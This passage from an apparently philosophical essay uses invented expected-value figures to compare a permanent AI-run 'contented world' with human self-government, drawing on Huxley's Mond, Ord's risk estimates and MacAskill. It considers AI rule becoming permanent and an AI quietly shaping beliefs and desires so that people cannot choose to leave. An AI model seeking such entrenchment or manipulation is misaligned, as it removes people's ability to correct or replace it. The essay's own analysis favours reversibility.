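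This story, like the similar ending of *AI 2027*, is not a counterexample to the sufficiency claim, because its people don't stay satisfied. But until the last day, the survivors' lives would feel the same under kind rulers. This practical point doesn't depend on how likely the story is.

### Locking it in

Suppose humanity has to choose between two futures. In one, an AI keeps everyone satisfied forever and nobody can undo the arrangement. In the other, people go on governing themselves, with more quarrels and unhappiness. On an invented scale where a ruined world is worth 0, suppose the contented world is worth 100 if satisfaction is enough and 20 if it isn't, while the self-governing world is worth 90 either way.

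Someone who is 80 per cent sure that satisfaction is enough should value the contented world at

(0.8 × 100) + (0.2 × 20) = 84.

That is less than 90, so this person should choose self-government despite thinking that the contented world is probably better. The contented world comes out ahead only if their confidence that it is better exceeds 87.5 per cent. On these numbers, the recoil from contented dystopias matters if it justifies a doubt of more than one in eight, even if it proves nothing.

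Much depends on the 20, however. If the contented world would be worth 60 even when satisfaction isn't enough, its expected value rises to 92 and it becomes the better option. With 80 per cent confidence, it is the better option whenever that figure is above 50. A reader whose low opinion of contented worlds comes from Huxley should therefore ask whether it still fits a world without castes or conditioning. Most people in Haybron and Kneer's experiments thought that deception makes a life less good, but not that it ruins it, which suggests a figure well above 20 for the surveyor's own life. MacAskill's argument supports a lower figure, because a permanent mistake could eliminate most of the value that the future might have had.

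The comparison so far assumes that neither world can end in ruin. If self-government carries a risk of ruin of about 6.7 per cent, its value falls from 90 to 84 and its advantage disappears. This is the best version of Mond's case for stability. He can admit that *Othello* is better than the feelies, and even that satisfaction may not be enough, and still argue that people who have just lived through a war with anthrax bombs can't risk the alternative.

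Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about one in six. If we treat that as the chance of ruin under self-government, the self-governing world is worth only 75, less than the contented world's 84. But he attributes the largest part of the risk to AI that doesn't share human aims, which he gives about a one-in-ten chance of causing such a catastrophe, and putting an AI permanently in charge does little to remove that danger. If the contented world carries the same one-in-ten risk, its value drops to 75.6, and the two worlds are almost level.

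The calculation changes more if people can try the contented world, find out whether satisfaction is enough, and return to self-government if it isn't.

| | If satisfaction is enough | If it isn't | Expected value at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contented world, permanent | 100 | 20 | 84 |
| Self-governing world, permanent | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Contented world that people can leave | 100 | 90 | 98 |

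Being able to leave adds 14 points, more than twice the gap between the two permanent worlds. But the figure of 98 is too high, because it is right only if people are certain to discover their mistake and act on it. They would need at least a 43 per cent chance of doing this for a world they can leave to beat permanent self-government. Vashti's neighbours would have had almost no chance, and an AI that shaped what people believed and wanted could reduce the chance to zero without physically stopping anyone from leaving.

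A self-governing society can also wait, and adopt the contented arrangement later if it learns that satisfaction is enough. With perfect knowledge, this option would also be worth 98, and the risk of ruin would have to be about 14 per cent, rather than 6.7, to reduce its value to 84. Waiting has the advantage that the arrangement won't already have pleased the people who eventually decide whether to adopt it.

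Mond therefore has to show that safety requires an arrangement nobody can undo. The results from Cyprus and Ireland don't show this, because he never tried giving people a temporary government they could vote to keep. If a limited authority with a fixed end date could prevent another war, it would provide the stability he wants and still let people change their minds.
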